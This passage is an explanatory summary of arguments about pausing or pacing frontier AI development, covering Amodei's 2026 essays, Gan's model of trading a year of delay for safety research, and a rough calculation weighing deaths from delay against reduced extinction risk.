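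Amodei takes a position between the two camps. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that today's models are much more informative and an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. It also objects to treating the risk as a fixed probability, because the risk depends on how carefully companies build AI. The simple formula for the argument from reform has this fault. It compares AI with reform but leaves out a third option, building the same AI more safely.

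Much of this disagreement depends on how much safety researchers can produce in the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then develops AI as fast as it originally planned. Because its computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to match the original pace, and can use the rest for safety. In one scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgment, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it is much less productive than the scenario assumes, the same protection could require years of delay.

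If superintelligence would eventually prevent nearly all deaths, postponing it by a year would allow up to 62 million deaths, or about 0.76% of the world's population. On a rough calculation that counts only people alive today and values every life equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If reforms in health and safety prevented a tenth of those deaths in the meantime, the threshold would fall to 0.68 points.
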